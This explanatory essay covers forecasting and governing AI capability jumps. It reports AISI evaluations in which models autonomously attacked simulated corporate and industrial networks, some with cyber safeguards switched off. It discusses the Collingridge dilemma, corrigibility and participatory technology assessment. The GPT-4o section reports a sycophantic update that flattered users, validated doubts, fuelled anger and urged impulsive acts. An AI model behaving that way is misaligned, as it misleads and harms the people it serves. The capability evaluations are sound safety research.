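The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

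Those exercises test single skills, so AISI also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

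The range was easier to attack than a real company's network in some important ways. The model started with access to the network, no defenders tried to stop it, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed. The product's name had not changed, so a customer who relied on the first test results would have underestimated the newer version.

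### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics said that Anthropic had exaggerated. One of their best arguments rested on GPT-5.5, which arrived 16 days after the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and had done better on some of the capture-the-flag tasks. With ten attempts each, a difference of one is too small to show which model is better at The Last Ones. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.5 widely, and no disaster had followed.

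Epoch AI thinks many of these comparisons were fair at the time but used the early version of Mythos Preview. The later version was also hard to distinguish from GPT-5.5 on older benchmarks, because both models were close to the maximum score. Newer, harder tests of exploit-building separated them. On The Last Ones, AISI later counted 6 successes in 10 for the newer Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The gap is wider, but the sample is still small.

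The sceptics have a stronger case on finding weaknesses. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities on record for 21 well-known organizations. Compared with the 2025 baseline, there were 142% more in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found as much with the same money. AISLE, a security startup, said that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. In curl, heavily audited software that developers had reportedly already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

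Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advance in finding weaknesses was unclear. Its practical advantage in finding them was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and rated each flaw's severity more accurately, which saves reviewers a lot of time.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice group 80,000 Hours and has been accused of alarmism, had called Mythos Preview "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He withdrew that claim in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, noting that iPhones are very hard to break into and that a model that finds weaknesses may still be unable to link enough of them together for a real break-in. He stood by the general alarm. In one direct comparison on the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181.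 Firefox's security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April. Wiblin roughly estimated that both the new model and a better system for running searches for weaknesses contributed a lot.

Wiblin also pointed out that the sceptics' account isn't very comforting. If GPT-5.5 was just as good, dangerous abilities were spreading faster than Anthropic had suggested. And if older models could already find the flaws, many organizations had been exposed for months without knowing it. The sceptics may be right that the jump was smaller than Anthropic implied, but then more of the surprise came from abilities nobody had looked for.

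### How fast AI hacking was already improving

Before Mythos Preview, AISI had reported in its Frontier AI Trends Report that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would take. By February 2026, its internal estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier rate. An outsider planning in March 2026 would probably still have been using the eight-month figure.

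Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

To get these figures, AISI estimates the length of task that a model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable across years, and this limit understates what the models can do. The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

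The largest problem is that only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could tell that it was far above trend but could not measure how far.

Other estimates also show rapid doubling. From METR's results for software tasks in general, AISI calculates that the length of task models can handle has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which studied models that preceded Mythos Preview, estimated doubling times for hacking of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A larger token budget can therefore make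 the same model look more than one doubling ahead.

### A harder test

After April, AISI built a harder range called Zero Energy. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted weak path for the model to find, and it follows many of the practices security experts recommend. The table shows how often models finished three of AISI's ranges.

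| Range | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

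The success rate rose from zero to 100% in the four months between OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Schaeffer and colleagues warned about metrics like a count of complete solves, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have been closer to success than its score suggests. The models also had their cyber safeguards switched off, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear, so the public could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

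### How long before everyone has it

Some warning comes after a capability already exists. If a company withholds a model or adds safeguards, other people have to wait for an unrestricted model that can do the same things. This is often an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run privately.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges, it matched a model nearly seven months older. Open models can also be very cheap. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable.

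A planner can use this measure without predicting any new capability, because the capability already exists and can be tested. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its figures did not show whether open models would repeat the April jump so quickly. A few months is short compared with the two years UC Davis Health needed for its checks.

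### What people could have known beforehand

A security manager who read AISI's published work in early 2026 could have known roughly how fast AI was improving at cyberattacks. AI was completing longer attacks every few months, and in 2025 it had begun to complete some expert-level tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, got halfway through The Last Ones range on average. The manager could reasonably have expected some model to finish the range within a year or so, and started fixing weak systems on that basis.

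The manager could not have known that the jump would happen in April or that the model would be seven months ahead of trend. More expertise would not have solved this. AISI had watched the April jump more closely than almost anyone and designed Zero Energy afterwards, but its chief executive was still surprised in December.

Testing provided details that no trend line contained. It showed that Mythos Preview had improved much more clearly at building exploits than at finding weaknesses, which affects how quickly a hospital needs to install security updates. It also showed that a later version of the model could do things the first could not. On Zero Energy, the models built and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its ranges before.

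AISI had those tests ready because it began tracking AI hacking in 2023, when models were little use to a hacker. As late as spring 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. An organization that chose its tests from a log of past incidents would have had no reason to start in 2023.

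## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and can its remedy work without forecasts?

An organization that waits for incidents before it tests for a danger will learn about it late, perhaps too late to do much, but one that acts earlier has to guess what the danger will be. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University in England, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and other writers named it the Collingridge dilemma. His less famous remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he thought would remove the need to predict. If he was right, a present-focused programme can do without forecasts.

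### The motor car in 1908

Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about the effects and be able to change the technology. He thought these conditions rarely hold at the same time. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge called the failure to foresee what a new technology will do the "prediction horn" of the dilemma, and the failure to change an established technology the "control horn".

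Collingridge's example is the motor car. In 1908, he says, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol or dependence on oil. By 1980 everyone knew about these effects, but they were very hard to fix.

A House of Lords debate of July 29, 1908 (Hansard, 1908) supports him on prediction. Lord Willoughby complained mainly about the dust that cars threw over cottages and market gardens. He also mentioned harm to horse breeding and accidents, which newspapers reported had killed 215 people in 1907. All these harms were already happening. A royal commission had investigated the dust and found that cars raised little of it below ten miles an hour and far more between twelve and twenty. This was competent present-focused work, but no amount of it would have identified lead as a problem, because oil companies did not start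 adding lead to petrol until the 1920s.

The debate gives less support to the idea that control was easy in 1908. Britain had only about 60,000 cars, but Lord Willoughby said drivers ignored the speed limit of 20 miles an hour and had "every possible social and financial influence behind them". Lord Montagu, a keen motorist, warned that drastic laws would damage a growing trade. Two years after the commission reported, the government still had no bill. Its spokesman hoped the delay would bring more agreement, so that the eventual law would "not have to be tinkered with continually". Collingridge would have advised passing a law sooner and adjusting it later. A technology can evidently become hard to control long before anyone knows its worst effects.

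### Decisions that are easy to correct

Most people who try to escape the dilemma try to predict better. Collingridge thought this was hopeless and worked on the control horn instead. He wanted people to choose decisions with high corrigibility, which means that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, that the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and that they can put it right quickly and at little expense. (AI researchers use the same word for an AI system that lets people correct it, which is a different idea.)

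He also described this advice as choosing systems that are easy to control and as keeping options open. A system is easy to control if it responds quickly to an adjustment and loses little performance while it does. One way to keep options open is to avoid relying on a single technology.

How bad a mistake is depends on its error cost, which is the damage it does until someone corrects it, and its control cost, which is the cost of applying the remedy. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that when nobody knows the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because an organization that abandons them loses less money. He sometimes also used "control costs" for the cost of staying flexible, which is separate because an organization pays it whether or not it makes a mistake.

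Suppose two hospitals buy the same faulty triage software, and the fault costs each of them $50,000 a month in emergency care for patients the software overlooks. St Mary's checks the software once a year and needs six months and $300,000 to replace it. At worst, the fault lasts 18 months, so the error cost is $900,000 and the control cost is $300,000, for a total of $1.2 million. St John's checks every month and can switch back to its old triage procedure within a month for $20,000. At worst, it loses $100,000 to the fault, for a total of $120,000. Neither hospital foresaw the fault, but St John's limits its loss by spending $200,000 a year on the extra checks and on keeping the old procedure in working order.

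### What makes a decision hard to correct

Collingridge's best-known obstacle is entrenchment. As people use a technology, they build other things around it, so changing it means changing those too. A hospital that has planned its staffing around a triage tool cannot drop the tool without finding more nurses. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that the people who profit from a technology also organize to defend it.

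Competition makes this worse. When every firm or country assumes the same future, they all compete to reach it sooner and nobody explores an alternative. Collingridge thought that competition also weakens people's ability to criticize what they are doing.

Collingridge thought experts were too optimistic, too technical and too close to the large organizations that commission their work. In the 1930s, for example, a single scientist, Robert Kehoe, was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings became the basis for an incorrect safety limit. As a result, ignorance about lead's effects lasted longer than necessary. Collingridge did not mind experts taking sides as long as other experts could challenge them, but secrecy and unequal funding often prevent that.

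Scale also makes a technology harder to correct. Collingridge studied nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These projects were slow to build, came in large units, and needed a lot of capital and specialized infrastructure. Large units can be cheaper to run if the original decision was right, but they are slow and expensive to correct if it was wrong.

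The last obstacle is what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow, and because they fear a shortage more than a surplus, they build extra power stations. People use more electricity when it is plentiful, so demand grows as expected and the planners build again. Insulating houses looks risky by comparison. The same could happen in a hospital that trains fewer triage nurses because it expects AI to do their work. In a few years it would need the AI, and its managers would think they had predicted well. This is a better reason to distrust forecasts than their inaccuracy, because comparing the forecast with the outcome would not reveal the mistake.

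### Popper, Lindblom and trial and error

Collingridge took his view of mistakes from Karl Popper, the philosopher of science. Popper held that scientists can never prove a theory, but that they make progress by trying to refute it. Collingridge similarly thought that nobody can show beforehand that a decision is right, so a rational person keeps looking for evidence that it is wrong. He therefore rejected Bayesian decision theory, in which people give each possible outcome a probability and choose the action with the best average result. In his view, people deciding on a new technology are usually in a state of ignorance, in which they cannot even list the possible outcomes.

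Collingridge took incrementalism from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The Science of Muddling Through* (1959), Lindblom recommended making small changes to the status quo, which can add up to large ones. The people affected should take part and keep adjusting to one another, which helps prevent the worst mistakes of central planning. Collingridge turned this into a rule that people should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps. He later added that trial and error needs groups that share power, each with a veto.

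A present-focused programme follows part of this advice by monitoring its systems for errors and fixing them. But Collingridge's remedy also applies before anything has gone wrong. He would have objected to a five-year contract for triage software that the hospital could not leave early, even if no incidents had been logged.

Many people who cite the dilemma leave this out. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation, a movement to make researchers and firms consider the social effects of their work, often cited Collingridge but seldom engaged with his arguments in depth. The same is true of work on AI policy. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) sets out both horns of the dilemma, then goes straight on to the "pacing problem", the law's inability to keep up with technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) mentions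 that Collingridge thought people could overcome the dilemma, but describes his solution only as governance that adapts to new evidence. This description is vague and omits his advice about what to buy and build in the first place.

Genus and Stirling also criticize Collingridge for never explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would get any influence over it. Constructive technology assessment later tried to fill this gap by bringing more people into design. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between incrementalism and problems that need large, urgent changes, such as climate change.

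That tension matters for capability jumps because trial and error works only if people learn faster than their situation changes. At the pace AI hacking was improving in early 2026, a security team that reviewed its defences once a year would learn mostly about attackers it no longer faced.

### Two attempts to change GPT-4o

OpenAI has faced both halves of the dilemma with GPT-4o, which it launched in ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated several times. On April 24, 2025, it began to release an update that its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release was complete on Friday, April 25. Staff watched the reactions over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late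 on Sunday. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, and they finished about 24 hours later, five days after the release began.

OpenAI had not predicted the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but the release process had no test for it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

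*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions learn, explains why noticing a problem may not be enough. An institution also needs a way for evidence to reach someone with the power to change a contract or withdraw a system, and that person has to give a reasoned response. At OpenAI, the testers' doubts did reach the people in charge, who gave more weight to the favourable numbers. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such doubts even when the numbers look good.

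Failing to predict the problem did limited damage because the decision was easy to correct. The old version still existed, users complained at once, and nobody had had time to depend on the new one. But restoring the old version could not help anyone who had already followed the model's bad advice. OpenAI also found the problem quickly because many users disliked the flattery. If they had enjoyed it, as the early testers apparently did, it might have lasted much longer.

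On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. Those users, some of whom had been using GPT-4o for 15 months, were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that by Sunday, August 10, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model would return. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that he announced its restoration on Tuesday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* adds that he promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

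*Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o to find out what had upset people. About 13% described depending on the model for work, such as a creative business that had used it as a partner. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Users also resented having no choice. Lai thinks this turned private grievances into a collective protest, although a study of posts cannot establish the cause. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English on X, so they give a good idea of why the protesters cared but not of how many other users agreed.

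The failed removal of GPT-4o shows how hard a model can be to withdraw once people have arranged their work and private lives around it. OpenAI had presented the removal as an upgrade and was not trying to stop a harm, but it would have faced the same users if it had discovered a serious danger in the model that August.

Users did not have a permanent veto, however. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, by which time only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. In the meantime, the company had made its newer models warmer and let users adjust their personality. The retirement went ahead on that date, though developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,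 2026) reports that some users were so unhappy that they built their own versions. OpenAI needed six months and an acceptable substitute to withdraw the model, whereas it had withdrawn the April update within days.

OpenAI could do both because GPT-4o ran on its own computers. A company that publishes an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, so publishing it is about as incorrigible as a decision can be by Collingridge's standard. A hospital has even less control over a capability jump, since it cannot roll back the model an attacker is using. It can only make its own decisions corrigible, such as which systems it connects to the internet and whether staff can disconnect them quickly.

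### How much corrigibility to buy

Croy agrees that corrigibility is valuable but points out that it costs money. An organization has to pay for monitoring, for the damage mistakes do, and for the time it takes to correct them. Nobody can measure these costs early in a technology's development, for the same reason that nobody can predict its effects. People in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution from cars could not have worked out the price of monitoring it either. Collingridge therefore tells people to choose the most corrigible path when, by his own account, they cannot tell what it will cost.

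No developer can spend its whole budget on finding and fixing errors, so it must decide how much to spend. St John's pays $200,000 a year for a procedure that saves it $1.08 million whenever it buys faulty software. The procedure is worth the money if St John's makes such a mistake every three years, but not if it does so every twenty. Collingridge was certain that mistakes would happen, but Croy replies that this is not enough to justify the expense, because the mistakes might be rare or trivial.

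Keeping options open has a similar problem. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite. People want more options that are worth having, and they need some idea of the future to recognize them. A hospital with three AI suppliers might feel flexible, but if all three products run on the same underlying model, having three contracts will not help when that model goes wrong.

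Collingridge had tried to avoid this difficulty by arguing that people can judge a system's flexibility from how quickly it responds to adjustments, without knowing how outside conditions will affect it. Croy answers that people build a system because they expect its benefits to exceed its costs, not just for its flexibility, and whether the benefits exceed the costs depends on outside conditions as well as on the system. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure, a faster and less flexible approach may be better.

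His own advice depends on how much people know. If they know nothing, he says, they have no reason to prefer a corrigible path and might as well choose at random. If they know a little, they should pursue several paths and make sure that some are corrigible. As their predictions improve, they can concentrate on the best ones. He thinks most technologies are somewhere in the middle. For example, the electric car was new in 1990, but people could predict its effects much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted the motor car's. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly argues that a new technology may carry familiar risks because innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table".

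The advice to choose at random goes too far. If two contracts are identical except that the hospital can leave only one of them early, it should sign that one, however little it knows, because it can always decide to stay. The objection becomes serious when the exit clause costs extra, as it usually does.

Croy applied his argument to computers in education. He favored programs that advise teachers over programs that make decisions for them, because teachers can adapt to new situations and notice errors. But he added that this would hold only until computers rivalled human judgment and learning. His choice of the more corrigible system therefore depended on a forecast about AI, and that forecast was safer in 1996 than it is now. It also depended on the human in charge correcting the system, and the doctors who reviewed the biased triage tool's scores hardly corrected them.

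### The forecast inside a budget

A budget, like the hospital's five-year contract, can contain a forecast that nobody has written down. Suppose it would cost an organization $2 million to prepare for a jump in AI hacking ability. Without preparation, it would lose $200 million in such a jump. Preparation would prevent a quarter of that loss, or $50 million.

A risk-neutral organization, which cares only about the average result, compares the certain $2 million with $50 million multiplied by the chance of a jump. The two are equal when that chance is 4% (2 ÷ 50). If the organization accepts the other figures but declines to pay, it is acting as though the chance of a jump during the period the preparation would cover is below 4%. The break-even chance depends on how well the preparation works.

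| Share of the $200m loss prevented | Amount saved in a jump | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20m | 10% |
| 25% | $50m | 4% |
| 50% | $100m | 2% |

Managers could have other reasons for declining. They may doubt that the preparation would work, though that is also a claim about the future, or they may have a better use for the money. If another project would turn the same $2 million into $6 million of benefits, a jump would have to be at least 12% likely before preparation was the better choice. Caution lowers the required probability. An organization that could survive losing $152 million but not $200 million should pay for preparation even if the chance of a jump is well below 4%.

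This decision only requires judging whether the chance of a costly jump in the next three years is above or below 4%, which is easier than estimating the exact chance. Two forecasters can disagree by twenty years about the most likely date for some capability and still agree that the chance is above 4%, in which case their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

### Choosing without probabilities

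Collingridge's defenders can reply that decision theory has rules for choosing without probabilities. One is minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have, given what actually happened. The organization works out the largest regret each choice could lead to and picks the choice for which it is smallest.

| Choice | Cost if no jump | Cost if a jump | Largest regret |
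|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | $2m | $152m | $2m |
| Do not prepare | $0 | $200m | $48m |

If the organization prepares and no jump comes, it has wasted $2 million. If it does not prepare and a jump comes, it loses $200 million instead of $152 million, so its regret is $48 million. It should therefore prepare, and it can decide this without estimating the chance of a jump.

The rule implicitly makes an assumption about likelihood. With one threat and one possible preparation, it favours paying whenever the preparation would save more than twice what it costs, which is what a risk-neutral organization would do if it thought the threat was 50% likely. That figure may not greatly overstate the likelihood of an AI jump. But a manager who applies the rule to every imaginable disaster, one at a time, will have to prepare for all those that pass this test, including very unlikely ones such as a meteorite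 strike.

Considering all the threats together does not solve the problem. Suppose the managers list 23 threats, each with the same costs as the AI jump and its own $2 million preparation, and assume that at most one will happen. Preparing for all 23 costs $46 million, which is the most they could regret. Preparing for none could leave them with a regret of $48 million, so they should prepare for everything. Then somebody adds two far-fetched threats. Preparing for all 25 would cost $50 million, which is more than $48 million, so now they should prepare for nothing. (Preparing for only some of them is worse in both cases, because the managers pay for those preparations and may still suffer one of the other threats.)

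Minimax regret produces sensible results only if somebody removes the far-fetched threats, which requires judging which ones are likely enough to matter. Somebody also has to estimate the $200 million loss and the share of it that preparation would prevent. Collingridge could not have accepted even the list of threats, since he thought that people facing a new technology cannot name all the possible outcomes. The rule suits people who know what might happen but not how likely it is, which is already a good deal to know about the future.

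### Which forecasts an organization can avoid

Collingridge's remedy removes the need for some forecasts. An organization does not need to know when the next capability jump will come, because a sensible exit clause or a tested way to disconnect a system is useful whenever it happens. Nor does it need to predict each fault in its software if it can withdraw the software within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Where the corrigible option costs no more than the alternative, the organization does not need to estimate probabilities either.

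Once corrigibility costs money, the organization needs a rough idea of how much it could lose, how much of that loss it could prevent, and whether the loss is likely enough to justify the expense. It can leave these estimates vague if the decision would be the same across the plausible range. But it cannot avoid making them, because any budget for preparation, even zero, implies some estimate of them.

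The remedy also needs a forecast of how fast AI will advance. A team that plans to learn from its mistakes assumes it will have time to do so, and an organization that refuses to think about the pace of AI cannot check that assumption.

The easiest forecast for an organization to make is about itself. A hospital may not know what AI will do in 2028, but it can find out which of its contracts run until then, which wards could no longer work without a particular tool, and how many nurses still know the old procedure. It can then predict fairly well which of its decisions will be hard to reverse, and change some of them before it knows why it might need to.

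## What do anticipatory governance and constructive technology assessment do instead of predicting?

A hospital can work out which decisions would be hard to reverse, but it also needs some idea of what could make it want to reverse them. Anticipatory governance and constructive technology assessment are two ways to get that idea without a forecast. Anticipatory governance means building a lasting capacity to notice and steer new technologies. Constructive technology assessment means bringing users, critics and regulators into the design of a technology while developers can still change it. Both respond to the Collingridge dilemma, and researchers tested both on nanotechnology.

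### Anticipation at Arizona State University

In 2003 the US Congress passed a law to promote nanotechnology that also called for research on its social effects and for regular public input. The National Science Foundation then gave Arizona State University $6.2 million over five years for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society. The centre organized its work around foresight, engagement and integration, the three activities that Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008) named in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*.

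Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, describes the centre's work and insists that anticipating differs from predicting. He traces the word to the Latin for taking hold of something beforehand and connects it with "capacity". In this sense, a hospital whose nurses can run a ward on paper has anticipated a computer failure, even if nobody there predicted one. His later article, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), describes anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread through society, for managing a technology while that is still possible.

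The centre's foresight work produced several plausible futures for people to argue about, rather than seeking the most likely one. For each of its "NanoFutures", staff wrote a short scene based on the scientific literature, such as one about a technology for enhancing human abilities. Nanotechnology researchers corrected the technical mistakes, and the centre then distributed the scene for discussion in classrooms and elsewhere. Staff also held scenario workshops with scientists, including a group developing a tabletop device to detect signs of disease in a little blood, urine or saliva before the patient had symptoms. Guston reports that this group changed its research focus after the workshop, but he does not describe the change.

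The staff soon realized they couldn't explain well what made a scene plausible, and in November 2009 they held an international workshop on the question. Guston suggests that plausibility could complement probability or even replace it. Plausibility can replace a numerical probability, but calling a scenario plausible is still a loose forecast.

To engage the public, the centre ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum in spring 2008, in which ordinary people in six places in the United States deliberated about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston thinks they reached discerning judgments about a technology that was still developing. But the forum was a demonstration, and he asks who would run one to influence policy.

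Integration meant getting social and natural scientists to work together. Barben and colleagues argue that the three activities have to happen together. Citizens need scenarios to discuss, the scenarios need scientists to keep them realistic, and the scientists need to hear what citizens value.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

The centre's main integration project was Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), led by Erik Fisher. It trained ten doctoral students, who carried out twenty laboratory studies in North America, western Europe and East Asia. The students watched scientists and explained what they did, as ordinary ethnographers do, but also tried to influence them through structured conversations about the decisions they were making. The students looked for "modulations", which *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026) defines as changes in what practitioners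 consider or do because of the embedded researcher.

Guston says that the scientists typically became more aware of the wider aspects of their work, that they changed some of their laboratory practices, and that they often stayed in contact with the students afterwards. This is encouraging, but he is summarizing his own centre's project and does not say how many laboratories changed. It is also hard to be sure what caused a change, because scientists change their methods for many reasons.

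In a separate project, a team joined one laboratory's normal meetings five times in a semester and discussed whatever ethical concerns its members raised. The members talked most about the treatment of their research animals, which were mainly primates. Early evaluations suggested that the discussions shifted the members' outlook. The discussions didn't require anyone to imagine the future, so a present-focused programme could hold similar ones without changing its principles.

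### Who meets in constructive technology assessment

Constructive technology assessment began in the Netherlands in the 1980s. In traditional technology assessment, experts estimated a technology's effects and reported them to policymakers. Schot and Rip, in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, describe the newer approach as a shift from assessing impacts to broadening how people design, develop and introduce technologies. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, wants all interested parties involved early and throughout the design process. According to *Adapt or perish?*, social scientists in this approach act as mediators instead of experts and organize "bridging events" between groups that seldom meet.

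These events usually include insiders, who are committed to a technology, and outsiders, who can choose something else. For example, an engineer developing a new blood test wants that test to succeed, while a doctor wants a reliable result and does not much mind which device produces it. Early in development, the engineer may know very little about what the doctor needs.

The organizers often give participants sociotechnical scenarios, which are stories about how a technology and the people around it might change each other. *Assessing the Sociocultural Impacts of Emerging Molecular Technologies*, which is about early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, calls such stories neither predictive nor completely fictitious. Scenario writers study the technology's history and how different groups are responding to it, then work out what could follow. The method comes from business strategy, where managers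 use several scenarios to check whether a plan would still work in unexpected circumstances.

### An afternoon in Utrecht

Van Merkerk (2007), in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, followed one of these exercises from beginning to end in the Netherlands, from May 2005 to February 2006. It concerned lab-on-a-chip technology, which shrinks laboratory tests onto a small chip so that, for example, family doctors could test blood in their own office.

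Van Merkerk sent the participants background information, including an overview of past technical advances for those who were not scientists. He interviewed each person individually for one to two hours and helped them build a scenario for the technology up to 2010. He asked about technical, economic, political and social developments and how they might affect one another. He then compared the resulting 54 scenarios to find the points on which people differed most, and turned those into a list of ten issues.

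Two of the four workshops were mainly for scientists and companies, and two also included outsiders, such as health professionals, policymakers, an insurer and a venture capitalist. Van Merkerk gives a full account of a mixed workshop at Utrecht University on February 1, 2006. The thirteen participants used computers to type suggestions and vote at the same time, so that nobody could dominate the meeting.

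Each participant could cast three votes across the ten issues. The question of what the "real" market would be in 2010 got the most votes, with eight. The desirability of self-testing got five, and the privacy and availability of genetic information got none. The participants discussed the market for half an hour, and more than half of them took an active part.

In the second round they proposed their own topics and chose to discuss how hard it is to get anything new into health care. Some useful devices had no developer because nobody knew who should take the lead or pay. Someone suggested small coalitions to develop, use and finance experiments. Others then questioned a health professional about the cost of finding out whether a device was worth its price. Van Merkerk had hoped for this kind of conversation, in which insiders learned from an outsider about an obstacle they would meet later.

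After that they brainstormed for ten minutes and came up with more than fifty ideas for devices and places to use them. Each person picked a favourite, and everyone scored the favourites from zero to ten for feasibility and desirability. Towards the end, someone asked why hardly anyone used the good devices that already existed. The participants suspected that the way health care is paid for was part of the reason, but not all of it.

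Van Merkerk interviewed the participants from all four workshops two months later, because he knew that enthusiasm from a workshop often fades once people return to work.

| Effect after two months | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Changed their own scenario, at least in details | 85% |
| Took more people or issues into account in their work | 75% |
| Told colleagues a different story about the technology | More than 70% |
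| Changed their attitude to collaboration | About 50% |
| Started something new | A few people |

About a quarter of those who took more into account, or roughly 19% of all participants, had also changed their strategy. But no insider had started anything with an outsider. One scientist explained that his projects were already running and he could change course only when new ones began.

Van Merkerk's conclusion that such exercises can at least partly get around the Collingridge dilemma goes somewhat further than his evidence. The dilemma is about changing a technology in time, but he found only a change in participants' views. He also relied on their own accounts and compared workshop designs with one another, not with people who had attended no workshop.

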